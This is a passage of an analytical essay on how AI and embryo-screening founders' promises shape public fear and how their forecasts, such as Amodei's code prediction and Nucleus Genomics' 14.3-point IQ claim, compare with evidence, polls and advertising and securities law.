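Extinction does poorly as a recruiting message for campaigners, even though it ought to score very high on dread. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find which would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

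Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. A simple score for a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message would score 1 if everyone always picked it as the most compelling, and 0 if people picked it as the most and least compelling equally often. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate everything highly.

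Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that it came last in every demographic group, but they also report that people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Each theme had three messages, so the wording of a single message could affect the theme's score. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the score for the mental health theme.

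The scores are relative, so warnings of extinction could rank last and still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. Their test did not compare these explanations, and participants may just have thought extinction unlikely.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But campaigning organizations benefit from the conclusion that AI safety needs a new communications strategy.

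Extinction warnings can persuade people who come to hear them. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, which included his talk, a moderated conversation and audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

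Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50 to 70 percent, while the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Participants chose from wide percentage bands, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people moved from one band to the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

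The audience was very different from the general public. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, a tenth of this audience's estimate before Soares spoke. People interested enough to attend may also have been unusually open to the argument. The survey had no comparison group, and although it was anonymous, some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

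The clearest pattern was that people who knew less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them. These groups are tiny, but if the pattern holds more widely, a founder's warning would have the most effect on people hearing the argument for the first time, and there are fewer of them every year.

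### Does it matter who is speaking?

The experiments so far vary the message people hear, so they provide little evidence about the speaker's effect. To isolate a founder's influence, researchers would have to show everyone the same statement, but attribute it to the head of an AI company for some people and to an academic for others. No published experiment appears to have done this with a named AI founder and then measured fear.

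*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw an imitation of a post on the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. Zhang randomly varied whether the risk was visible or invisible, and whether the source was an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants then rated their fear of AI and the credibility of the information. Zhang released the data with a description of the design but no findings.

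Even a full analysis would leave room for doubt. With about 106 participants per source, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two sources of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but many effects in persuasion research are smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations equally reliably would take about 1,600 people per source. A company's name may also have less effect than a famous person's, and Chinese readers may view AI companies differently than American readers do.

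King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 British adults conducted in the second half of April. Fifty-six percent agreed with Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Only 25 percent agreed with the World Economic Forum's forecast that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030.

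Bobby Duffy, one of the directors behind the research, said the public's fear was perhaps no surprise given predictions like this from figures such as Amodei. But the two forecasts differ in content as well as source, so the survey cannot show that Amodei was more persuasive than the Forum. A nearly identical share, 57 percent, expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it created. Many respondents may have agreed with Amodei because they already believed what he predicted. Researchers could test this by showing his prediction to some people with his name, to others with an economist's name, and to a third group with no name.

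### Did fear rise after the warnings?

Polls repeated over several years can show whether opinion changed when founders spoke. In November 2023, six months after the extinction statement, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 Americans how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth." About 43 percent were very or somewhat concerned.

Since then, opinion has split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026 among liberals but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Founders' warnings reached both groups, so they alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have heard the warnings more often or from people they trusted more, or they may have been reacting to the Trump administration's support for the AI industry.

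Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026. If the warnings of 2023 had caused lasting alarm, attitudes should have worsened sooner. The trend depends on the survey question, though. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life has grown over the years, and that young adults' concern has continued to climb.

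September 2026 provides a closer test, since Coxon's post and Amodei's call for a slowdown dominated the news that month. Quinnipiac asked at the end of March and again at the end of September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March despite a month of extinction warnings and a summer of AI incidents. The warnings may have had more effect on people's views about human survival, which this question did not cover.

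People also seem to distinguish between the dangers that founders describe. In the September poll, 52 percent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

### The argument over jobs in April 2026

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the AI industry's own talk for turning people against AI. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, connected Lehane's complaint to forecasts about work, including Amodei's and a prediction by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within a year to 18 months. An NBC News poll found that 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively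 and 46 percent negatively.

Lehane spoke a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The suspect had written a manifesto warning of human extinction, so the attack is weak evidence of the effect of job forecasts. Someone had also shot at the house of an Indiana councilman who supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. We can't infer from either case what most people think or why.

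The polls partly support Lehane. In April 2025, 56 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Amodei made his prediction the next month, and by March 2026 the share had reached 70 percent. Little in the national economy directly explained the increase. Employers added 178,000 jobs that March, unemployment was 4.3 percent, and most executives in a survey of 6,000 had seen little effect from AI. Forecasts are therefore a likely source of the added fear.

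But the fear is older than the forecasts Lehane was complaining about. In Battiston and colleagues' survey in late 2024, 66 percent of people who had read no statement already expected AI to reduce employment. Amodei may have strengthened this belief or given people a number to quote. Announced layoffs could also frighten people without changing the national unemployment rate. Jack Dorsey's company Block and the social media company Snap had both cited AI when cutting staff. Angelo adds electricity bills and dangers to children as reasons for the backlash.

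Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people fear it. In a survey by Anthropic, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who never used it. This fits the finding that unfamiliar risks seem worse, but people who expect AI to take their jobs may also avoid using it. YouGov questioned nearly 52,000 Americans for the survey in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. Their leading hope was that AI would help cure disease, and their leading fear was job loss. Founders often talk about both, but people wanted cures and worried about work long before AI companies existed.

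The public appears to have accepted founders' warnings more readily than their promises. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* is therefore at most half right when it argues that founders are now baffled because the public took them at their word. Lehane's remedy was to explain the benefits better. Battiston and colleagues' results suggest this will be hard, because one pessimistic statement moved opinion about two and a half times as far as an optimistic one. Lehane also had a commercial reason to want less frightening talk, particularly from a competitor.

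### Embryos: disease and traits

Public opinion on embryos depends much more on the purpose of the technology. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2024) surveyed more than 1,400 US adults on whether they approved of screening embryos for different conditions and traits. In a similar question about gene editing in 2018, Pew Research Center asked whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics for a given reason would be an appropriate use of medical technology or would take it too far.

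| Technology and purpose | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Screening for physical health conditions | 77% |
| Screening for psychiatric conditions | 72% |
| Screening for behavioral traits | 36% |
| Screening for physical traits | 30% |
| Editing to treat a serious disease present at birth | 72% |
| Editing to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life | 60% |
| Editing to make a baby more intelligent | 19% |

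Editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease was about as popular as screening for psychiatric conditions, and far more popular than screening for height or eye color. Perceived benefit can explain this, but dread and unfamiliarity cannot, since editing is the newer and more alarming technique. Siddiqui and Harrington both present their work as a way to prevent disease, a purpose most Americans already accept. Sadeghi, who also sells predictions of height and intelligence, has to persuade a more skeptical public.

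Support weakens when people think about how companies would develop the technology. In the same Pew survey, only about a third considered gene editing appropriate if it required testing on human embryos. Preventive and Origin Genomics would have to do such tests to show that editing is safe. Support also depends on how the question is worded. When Pew asked in 2021 whether widespread editing to reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good for society, 39 percent said yes, 30 percent said no and 30 percent were unsure.

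Furrer and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave a smaller group a list of possible concerns about screening before asking for an opinion. Those people were less likely to approve and more often unsure. Many people evidently have no firm view of embryo screening, so the first person to describe it to them, whether a founder, a doctor or a critic, may have considerable influence.

Approving of a technology is also different from wanting to use it. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked more than 6,800 Americans to imagine that they could raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 percent. About 68 percent were more likely than not to use a test preparation course to do so, compared with 38 percent for embryo screening and 28 percent for gene editing. The share for editing was still higher than the share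 who told Pew that editing for intelligence was appropriate, although the samples, dates and questions differ.

Meyer and colleagues told some participants that most people in their position used the service, and others that few did. The first group was more willing to use it. Siddiqui's prediction that embryo screening will become the ordinary way to have a baby could work similarly, by making parents feel they would be the exception if they declined. But nobody has tested her words on prospective parents. All of these surveys took place before Nucleus launched its embryo service and Preventive announced its funding, so they measure what the public thought before those founders became well known.

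## Have the promises come true?

A founder who predicts that AI will soon write most code can later point to one company, or one good month, and declare success. To prevent this, whoever scores the prediction has to settle its exact wording, its deadline, its scope (one company, one country or the whole world) and the measurement that would count as success before looking at the outcome.

A fair record of founders' promises has to count the ones that are too vague to score. Suppose a founder makes 20 predictions, 12 of which have no date or test, and gets six of the other eight right. The founder was right on 75 percent of the predictions that can be scored, but only 30 percent of all 20. Publishing only the first figure rewards vagueness, because a founder can raise it by leaving the date off any doubtful prediction.

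A probability is easier to hold founders to than the word "could." Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores close to 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. AI founders seldom give probabilities for their promises, so people mostly have to score the promises as right or wrong.

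### Six statements about AI

The table lists criteria for judging whether six well-known statements by founders have come true. Some of the outcomes were already known when the criteria were set in December 2026, so the criteria follow the founders' own words as closely as possible.

| Statement | Due | Scope | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road "next year" | End of 2020 | Tesla | Cars that can carry passengers without a driver |
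| Altman, September 2024: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | No fixed date | The world | None agreed |
| Amodei, October 2024: 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten, once powerful AI arrives | No fixed date | Biology | None agreed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | All code | Share of new code |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Not stated | Number of such jobs |
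| Altman, October 2025: an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI | None stated |

Two of the six are too vague to score, one is not yet due, and three have passed their dates.

Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In October 2025, just after the deadline, he said it had already come true inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) gives the firmest figure, which is a year newer and comes from the company's filing to sell shares, where a false number could bring lawsuits. At Anthropic, then, the forecast came true either roughly on time or up to a year late.

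But Amodei did not limit his forecast to Anthropic. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do just over 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Firms that do not use AI still write some code, and they would have to write less than a tenth of the total for AI to write 90 percent. That seems unlikely even now, so the forecast almost certainly did not come true on time for software in general.

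A high share of AI-written code also doesn't show that programmers are writing less. According to Anthropic's filing, the daily code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. If its engineers still typed as much as they did in 2024, Claude's additions would have reduced their share to about 2 percent.

OpenAI's "research intern" was a goal rather than a forecast, and Altman said at the time that the company might fail completely. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. Altman had named the month but no pass mark, so the claim that the company met its goal on time rests on its judgment of its own system. According to a follow-up in November, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79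 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. For its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, OpenAI could publish the tasks and the pass mark now and let outsiders run the test.

Along with his forecast about entry-level jobs, Amodei said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. US unemployment was still far lower in March 2026, and the earliest date in his forecast has passed, but the forecast runs until May 2030. Before then, someone should decide which jobs are entry-level and whether a job that a company never advertises counts as eliminated. A count of layoffs would miss much of what he described, because a firm can shrink by hiring fewer graduates without laying anybody off.

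Musk expected a software update to turn Teslas already on the road into driverless taxis. His forecast clearly failed, as Tesla had no driverless taxis at the end of 2020. It began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. The test has to specify carrying passengers without a driver, because if "robotaxi" meant only a car with the right cameras and computer, Musk could claim to have come close.

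Taken as a whole, the two vague statements support Belsunces's argument that nobody can check promises about AGI, but people can sometimes check part of a vague promise. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and he thought such AI might arrive as early as 2026. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof does not show that Claude could have done it alone, but it meets the mathematical part of the definition better than most people expected in 2024.

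Six famous statements cannot show how often founders' predictions come true, because people remember the boldest predictions and the worst failures. A better sample would include every prediction a founder made in, say, a year of interviews.

### Forecasts that AI would fail

Forecasts of slow progress should be tested in the same way. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of them, thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least." In July 2025 Epoch added a harder tier, on which the best model at the time scored about 5 percent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If "several years" means at least three, Tao's forecast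 was wrong by more than a year.

Professional forecasters did no better on a related question. In a 2022 tournament organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, which gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists 0.84 (lower is better). A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One question is not enough to judge either group, though, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries.

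Skeptics can be vague too. Marcus called a 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a claim with no date or measurement. Models have improved greatly since then, but he can still say that the wall lies elsewhere, for instance in reliability, and he would have some evidence. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and slight variations.

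### What choosing the best embryo can gain

No child whose parents chose an embryo by its predicted IQ has grown up yet, so nobody can compare those promises with results. The accuracy of the embryo's DNA sequencing can be checked sooner. BioNews reported that the DNA of the first Orchid baby, born in late 2023, matched what the company had read from the embryo. Even without results for the predictions, anyone can calculate how much selecting embryos by a score of a given accuracy could achieve.

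The calculation has three steps:

1. Let σ be the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ. For IQ it is 15 points. If a score's correlation with the trait is r, the score's predictions have a standard deviation of r × σ across the population.
2. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. On average, half of the variance in a genetic score lies within families. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of r × σ ÷ √2.
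3. The highest of several random draws from a bell curve tends to lie above the average, and further above it with more draws. E(n) is that expected distance in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

Multiplying these gives the expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over one that the couple picks at random:

gain = E(n) × r × σ ÷ √2

Researchers usually report r², the share of the variation in a trait that a score explains. If a score explains 5 percent of the variation in IQ, r is about 0.224. With ten embryos, the gain is

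1.54 × 0.224 × 15 ÷ 1.414 ≈ 3.7 IQ points

With five embryos it falls to about 2.8 points, and with two to 1.3.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a close approximation of this formula and checked it by simulation. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random into 500 imaginary couples and simulated ten embryos for each couple. Their polygenic score explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. The highest-scoring embryo's predicted IQ was about 3 points above its family's average.

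Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Going from ten embryos to 100 raises E(n) from 1.54 to 2.51, so ten times as many embryos increase the gain by only 63 percent. Doubling r doubles the gain, but the company's predictor must then explain four times as much of the variation.

The formula assumes that genetic effects add up and that the scores follow a bell curve. It also assumes that parents do not tend to choose partners with similar scores, that every embryo could become a baby and that the couple cares about only one trait. Finally, it assumes that the score works as well for future children as for the adults on whom researchers tested it. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the gain is usually smaller. For example, a couple who also wants to avoid diabetes may have to pass over the embryo with the highest score for IQ.

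The value of r needs the most care, because a score can predict well among strangers and poorly among siblings. Parents pass on DNA, and their genes also affect the home they provide. If educated parents buy more books, a score may partly reflect the books. Siblings grow up with the same books, so that part of the score doesn't help predict differences between them. According to UC Davis, a score for years of education accounts for about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5 percent among siblings, and almost none among people of color. The drop from 15 to 5 percent cuts r, and therefore the gain, by about 42 percent. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that scores for cognitive and behavioral traits often lose much of their accuracy among siblings, while scores for most other traits lose little.

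A particular family also can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a generous case in which a score explained 15 percent of the variation in IQ and, together with the parents' IQs, accounted for the entire genetic contribution. If average parents chose from ten embryos, their child's IQ would still have a 95 percent chance of falling anywhere between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below the population average.

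### The 14.3 points

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics introduced Vitruvian, a set of models for scoring embryos. Sadeghi said its intelligence model could "optimize" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). The company's figure is 14.3 points for ten embryos.

Parents would probably take this as an improvement over the child they would otherwise have had. The formula shows how accurate the score would then need to be:

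r = 14.3 ÷ (1.54 × 10.6) ≈ 0.88

Here 10.6 is 15 ÷ √2. Such a score would explain about 77 percent of the variation in IQ, near the top of the usual estimates for all genetic effects combined. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common genetic variants could explain a little over 33 percent. That would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points.

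Nucleus's figure instead compares the best embryo with the worst, which doubles the gap and lowers the required r to 0.44. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that 14.3 points separate the highest-scoring embryo from the lowest, and that the company's own method gives an advantage of about 7.2 points over an average embryo. Nucleus tested the model on roughly 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and reported that it explained about 19 percent of the variation within families, which corresponds to an r of 0.44 (the square root of 0.19). The formula also reproduces the company's figure of 10.8 points between the best and worst of five embryos.

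The company's arithmetic is correct, but it compares against the embryo with the lowest score, a comparison few parents would ask about. Without the test, a couple would get an embryo with an average score, so the benefit of testing would be 7.2 points.

Even the 7.2-point gain assumes that the 19 percent figure is accurate. Herasight, a competitor, measured a correlation of about 0.36 for its own score within families and 0.40 between them, according to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*. At 0.36, the gain from ten embryos would be 5.9 points. Herasight's correlation rose to 0.45 after the company corrected for the imprecision of a short intelligence test. The correction is reasonable, but it can make two companies' scores look different when only their statistical methods differ. Outside researchers could find out which model is better by testing both on the same siblings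 with the same intelligence test.

The same check applies to Herasight's advertising. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, reports that a Herasight scientist said customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points. With the corrected correlation of 0.45, a couple would need about 20 embryos to expect a 9-point gain. With a correlation of 0.36, they would need more than 60.

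The computational biologist Lior Pachter raised a different objection to Nucleus's figures. He said the 10.8 points for five embryos depend on the assumption that people do not choose partners who resemble them, which is false for cognitive traits. He is right that this makes the figure too high, because embryos vary less when their parents have similar genes for a trait, but the error is probably modest. If partners' scores had correlated at 0.1 for generations, the spread among embryos would be about 5 percent smaller, and 10.8 points would become 10.2.

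With a correlation of 0.44 between score and IQ, the higher-scoring of two embryos from the same couple would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Among ten embryos, the one with the highest score will often not be the one that would have the highest IQ. An advertising review body has asked Nucleus to change claims that it can identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ.

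### Half of a small risk

Screening for a disease can cut a small risk by a large percentage and still help few children, as with type 1 diabetes. Suppose 1 percent of children would develop a disease and screening halves that risk. The relative reduction is 50 percent, but the absolute reduction is half a percentage point, from 10 in 1,000 children to 5 in 1,000. Screening therefore spares one child in 200. It makes no difference for the other 199 couples, because 198 of their children would have stayed healthy anyway and one develops the disease despite screening.

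Schizophrenia comes close to this example. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) calculated that choosing the lowest-risk embryo out of five could cut the risk by 52 percent. The child's chance of never developing schizophrenia would rise from 99 to about 99.5 percent. At Orchid's price of $2,500 per embryo, 200 couples with five embryos each would pay $2.5 million to prevent one case, before the cost of IVF. The price also covers information on other diseases, so this overstates the cost of each benefit, but a couple worried only about schizophrenia would pay $12,500 for about a 1 in 200 chance of preventing it.

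Scores too weak to change IQ much can still halve the risk of a disease. Lencz and colleagues explain this with a model in which everyone has some level of liability to a disease, made up of genes and environment, and people above a certain threshold become ill. Most of those people are only just above the threshold, so a small reduction in liability would keep many of them healthy. In their example, doctors diagnose everyone with an IQ below 70 with cognitive impairment, and about a third of those diagnosed have IQs between 67.5 and 70. Raising everyone's IQ by 2.5 points would therefore cut diagnoses by about a third.

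The reduction in risk also depends heavily on how parents use the score. Lencz and colleagues found that if parents only rule out embryos in the riskiest 2 percent and then choose at random from the rest, the risk falls by less than 10 percent with today's scores. Most people who get a disease do not have extreme scores, so ruling out the riskiest embryos prevents few cases.

Embryo selection offers larger absolute benefits for common diseases. More than 20 percent of Americans develop type 2 diabetes. Lencz and colleagues estimated that choosing from five embryos could cut that risk by 43 percent if a score captured the full effect of common genetic variants, which would spare roughly one child in 12 from the disease. Published estimates vary widely. Porneso puts the reduction from a powerful score at no more than 15 percent. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Genomic Prediction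 in which the risk falls from 30 to 20 percent, a cut of one third.

In *Genomics Goes Public* (October 2025), Nucleus Genomics said couples with five embryos could expect "a greater than 50% risk reduction" in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. That looks high compared with the estimates above. The claim may hold for Alzheimer's, where a single gene has an unusually large effect. For type 2 diabetes it exceeds even the maximum that Lencz and colleagues calculated, and for type 1 it exceeds ASRM's estimate of 35 percent. Including rare variants might make the predictions somewhat more accurate. Comparing the chosen embryo with the riskiest one instead of a random one would also raise the figure, but with no added benefit.

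*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) compared choosing an embryo by its genetic score for breast cancer with the usual method of grading how healthy it looks. The two choices typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that difference would noticeably change a child's health.

Lowering one risk can also raise another. In Scientific American's *A New Era of Designer Babies May Be Based on Overhyped Science*, the epidemiologist Peter Kraft warned that variants linked to a lower risk of breast cancer might be linked to a higher risk of something else. Lencz and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for two diseases whose genetic risks are weakly negatively correlated. If each disease affects 5 percent of people or fewer, choosing the embryo with the lowest genetic risk of one disease from among five raises the risk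 of the other by about 6 percent of its original level. That trade-off is usually worthwhile, but not if the second disease is much worse.

Siddiqui said on a podcast in 2021 that parents could now "stack the odds against disease." That is true if a score predicts disease even slightly better than chance. Parents need to know how much the odds improve, for which disease and compared with what. Without those details, the promise belongs with the others that are too vague to judge.

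### What accuracy says about the three views

If founders' statements are sincere forecasts, some can be wrong, but the errors should include predicting too little as well as too much. Musk was years too early, and Amodei's forecast about code was too early for software in general. None of the three statements that have come due predicted too little. Either optimism or salesmanship could explain this, and three statements are too few to tell. The forecasts may still have been useful. An official who prepared for Amodei's forecast in March 2025 would have been early, while one who relied on Tao's would have had less than two years to prepare for what happened. If preparing late does more harm than preparing early, a founder whose dates are somewhat too soon can be a better guide than a cautious expert.

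The 14.3-point figure is good evidence for critics who say that promises serve the people who make them. The number is correct, but Nucleus chose the comparison that doubles it. Reporting a relative risk can make a product look better in the same way. Checking whether founders tell the truth will therefore miss much of what the critics object to, and regulators would learn more by asking which true figure a company left out. In AI, though, the results of 2026 rule out the broader charge that founders made up the capabilities they were selling.

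If promises help to make the future, founders' predictions should be most accurate where money and effort can change the outcome. OpenAI met its goal for a research intern after directing staff and computing power toward it, and Amodei's prediction was more accurate for Anthropic's code than for everyone else's. But insiders also know their own companies' plans, so they would predict their companies' progress better even if their promises had no influence. Musk also missed his predictions for Tesla even though he controlled the company.

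## Who can hold founders to their promises?

A founder who misses a forecast has usually broken no law. US courts punish false statements about the present much more readily than wrong predictions, and they mostly disregard vague praise, which lawyers call puffery.

| Kind of statement | Example | When the speaker may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Our laboratory can run this test today | It is false and would matter to a buyer or investor |
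| Forecast or opinion | AI could cure most diseases within ten years | The speaker does not believe it, or leaves out facts that make it misleading |
| Vague praise | "Have your best baby" | Almost never, because no reasonable person would rely on it |

The slogan comes from posters that Nucleus Genomics put up around New York, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* In a fraud case, the accuser usually also has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

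In January 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, of defrauding investors. She had promised to transform medicine with a few drops of blood, but much of the evidence was about the company's existing business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices share sales, said Theranos had told investors that the US military was using its devices in Afghanistan, though the military had never used them there. Theranos also said it would bring in more than $100 million in 2014, but it brought in little more than $100,000. A forecast can miss by that much without being fraud, but Holmes could see how little her company was earning.

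Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla's Model 3 fared better in court. In 2017 Tesla said it was on track to make 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of the year. It built only 260 in the third quarter. Investors sued, claiming that an employee had told Musk well beforehand that there was "zero chance" of reaching the target. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The judges treated "on track" as part of the forecast, since any company that announces a goal implies that it can reach it. The investors needed to identify a specific false statement about the state of the factory at the time.

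### Why a first share sale is different

Tesla benefited from a 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Under this law, investors cannot win a private suit over a listed company's forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Either protection is enough, so many courts will excuse a labeled forecast with meaningful warnings even if the speaker knew it was false. This is why companies attach notices like the one Brown found below Celera's genomics news.

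Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. People who buy a company's first public shares have no history of public accounts to compare with its promises, so they depend heavily on the offering document. If that document contains an important false statement, they can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

The exclusion covers the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026, so the company cannot rely on the 1995 law. The document's forecasts are still not automatically unlawful if they turn out wrong, and courts may consider its 90 pages of risk warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in such a document can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having consulted a lawyer. An AI company that forecast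 safe and rapid progress while leaving out failed internal tests might have a similar problem.

Amodei's essays are a harder case because they were not part of the filing, so lawyers could argue over whether he wrote them "in connection with" the share sale. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the 1995 law can protect its new forecasts.

Time limits weaken the remedy too. Buyers have at most three years from the offering, until late 2029, to sue over the document. The period in which Amodei forecasts cures for most major diseases starts in 2031. Investors can sue over what Anthropic knew in 2026, but they will have to decide whether to do so before they learn if the forecast was right.

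### The advertising ruling on Nucleus

Advertisers need evidence before they make a claim, so others can challenge a prediction without waiting for it to fail. On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change its advertising. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported that marketing for the company's IVF+ service had overstated how accurately the service could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye color. According to a Startup Fortune article on Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics* page, NAD objected to the message that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ.

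NAD judges evidence against what consumers will probably understand from an ad, even if the advertiser intended a narrower scientific meaning. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) drew this lesson from an earlier decision about Niagen, a supplement company. By that standard, a study linking Nucleus's score to IQ would support an ad that reported the link, but not one that led parents to think the company could pick out their cleverest child. At the accuracy Nucleus reports, parents using the score to choose between even two embryos would pick the less clever one more than a third of the time.

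The National Advertising Division (NAD) made a similar distinction in March in a decision about Viome's saliva test. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain CancerDetect® Claims Supported* (2026), NAD accepted that Viome had a reasonable basis for saying it could detect biological signs associated with early oral and throat cancer. But it recommended changes to messages about diagnosing cancer, because detecting these signs is not the same as diagnosing the disease.

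Nucleus said it would appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, where a panel reviews the case again. Niagen also appealed, and in May a panel still recommended that it drop or change several health claims, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen* (2026).

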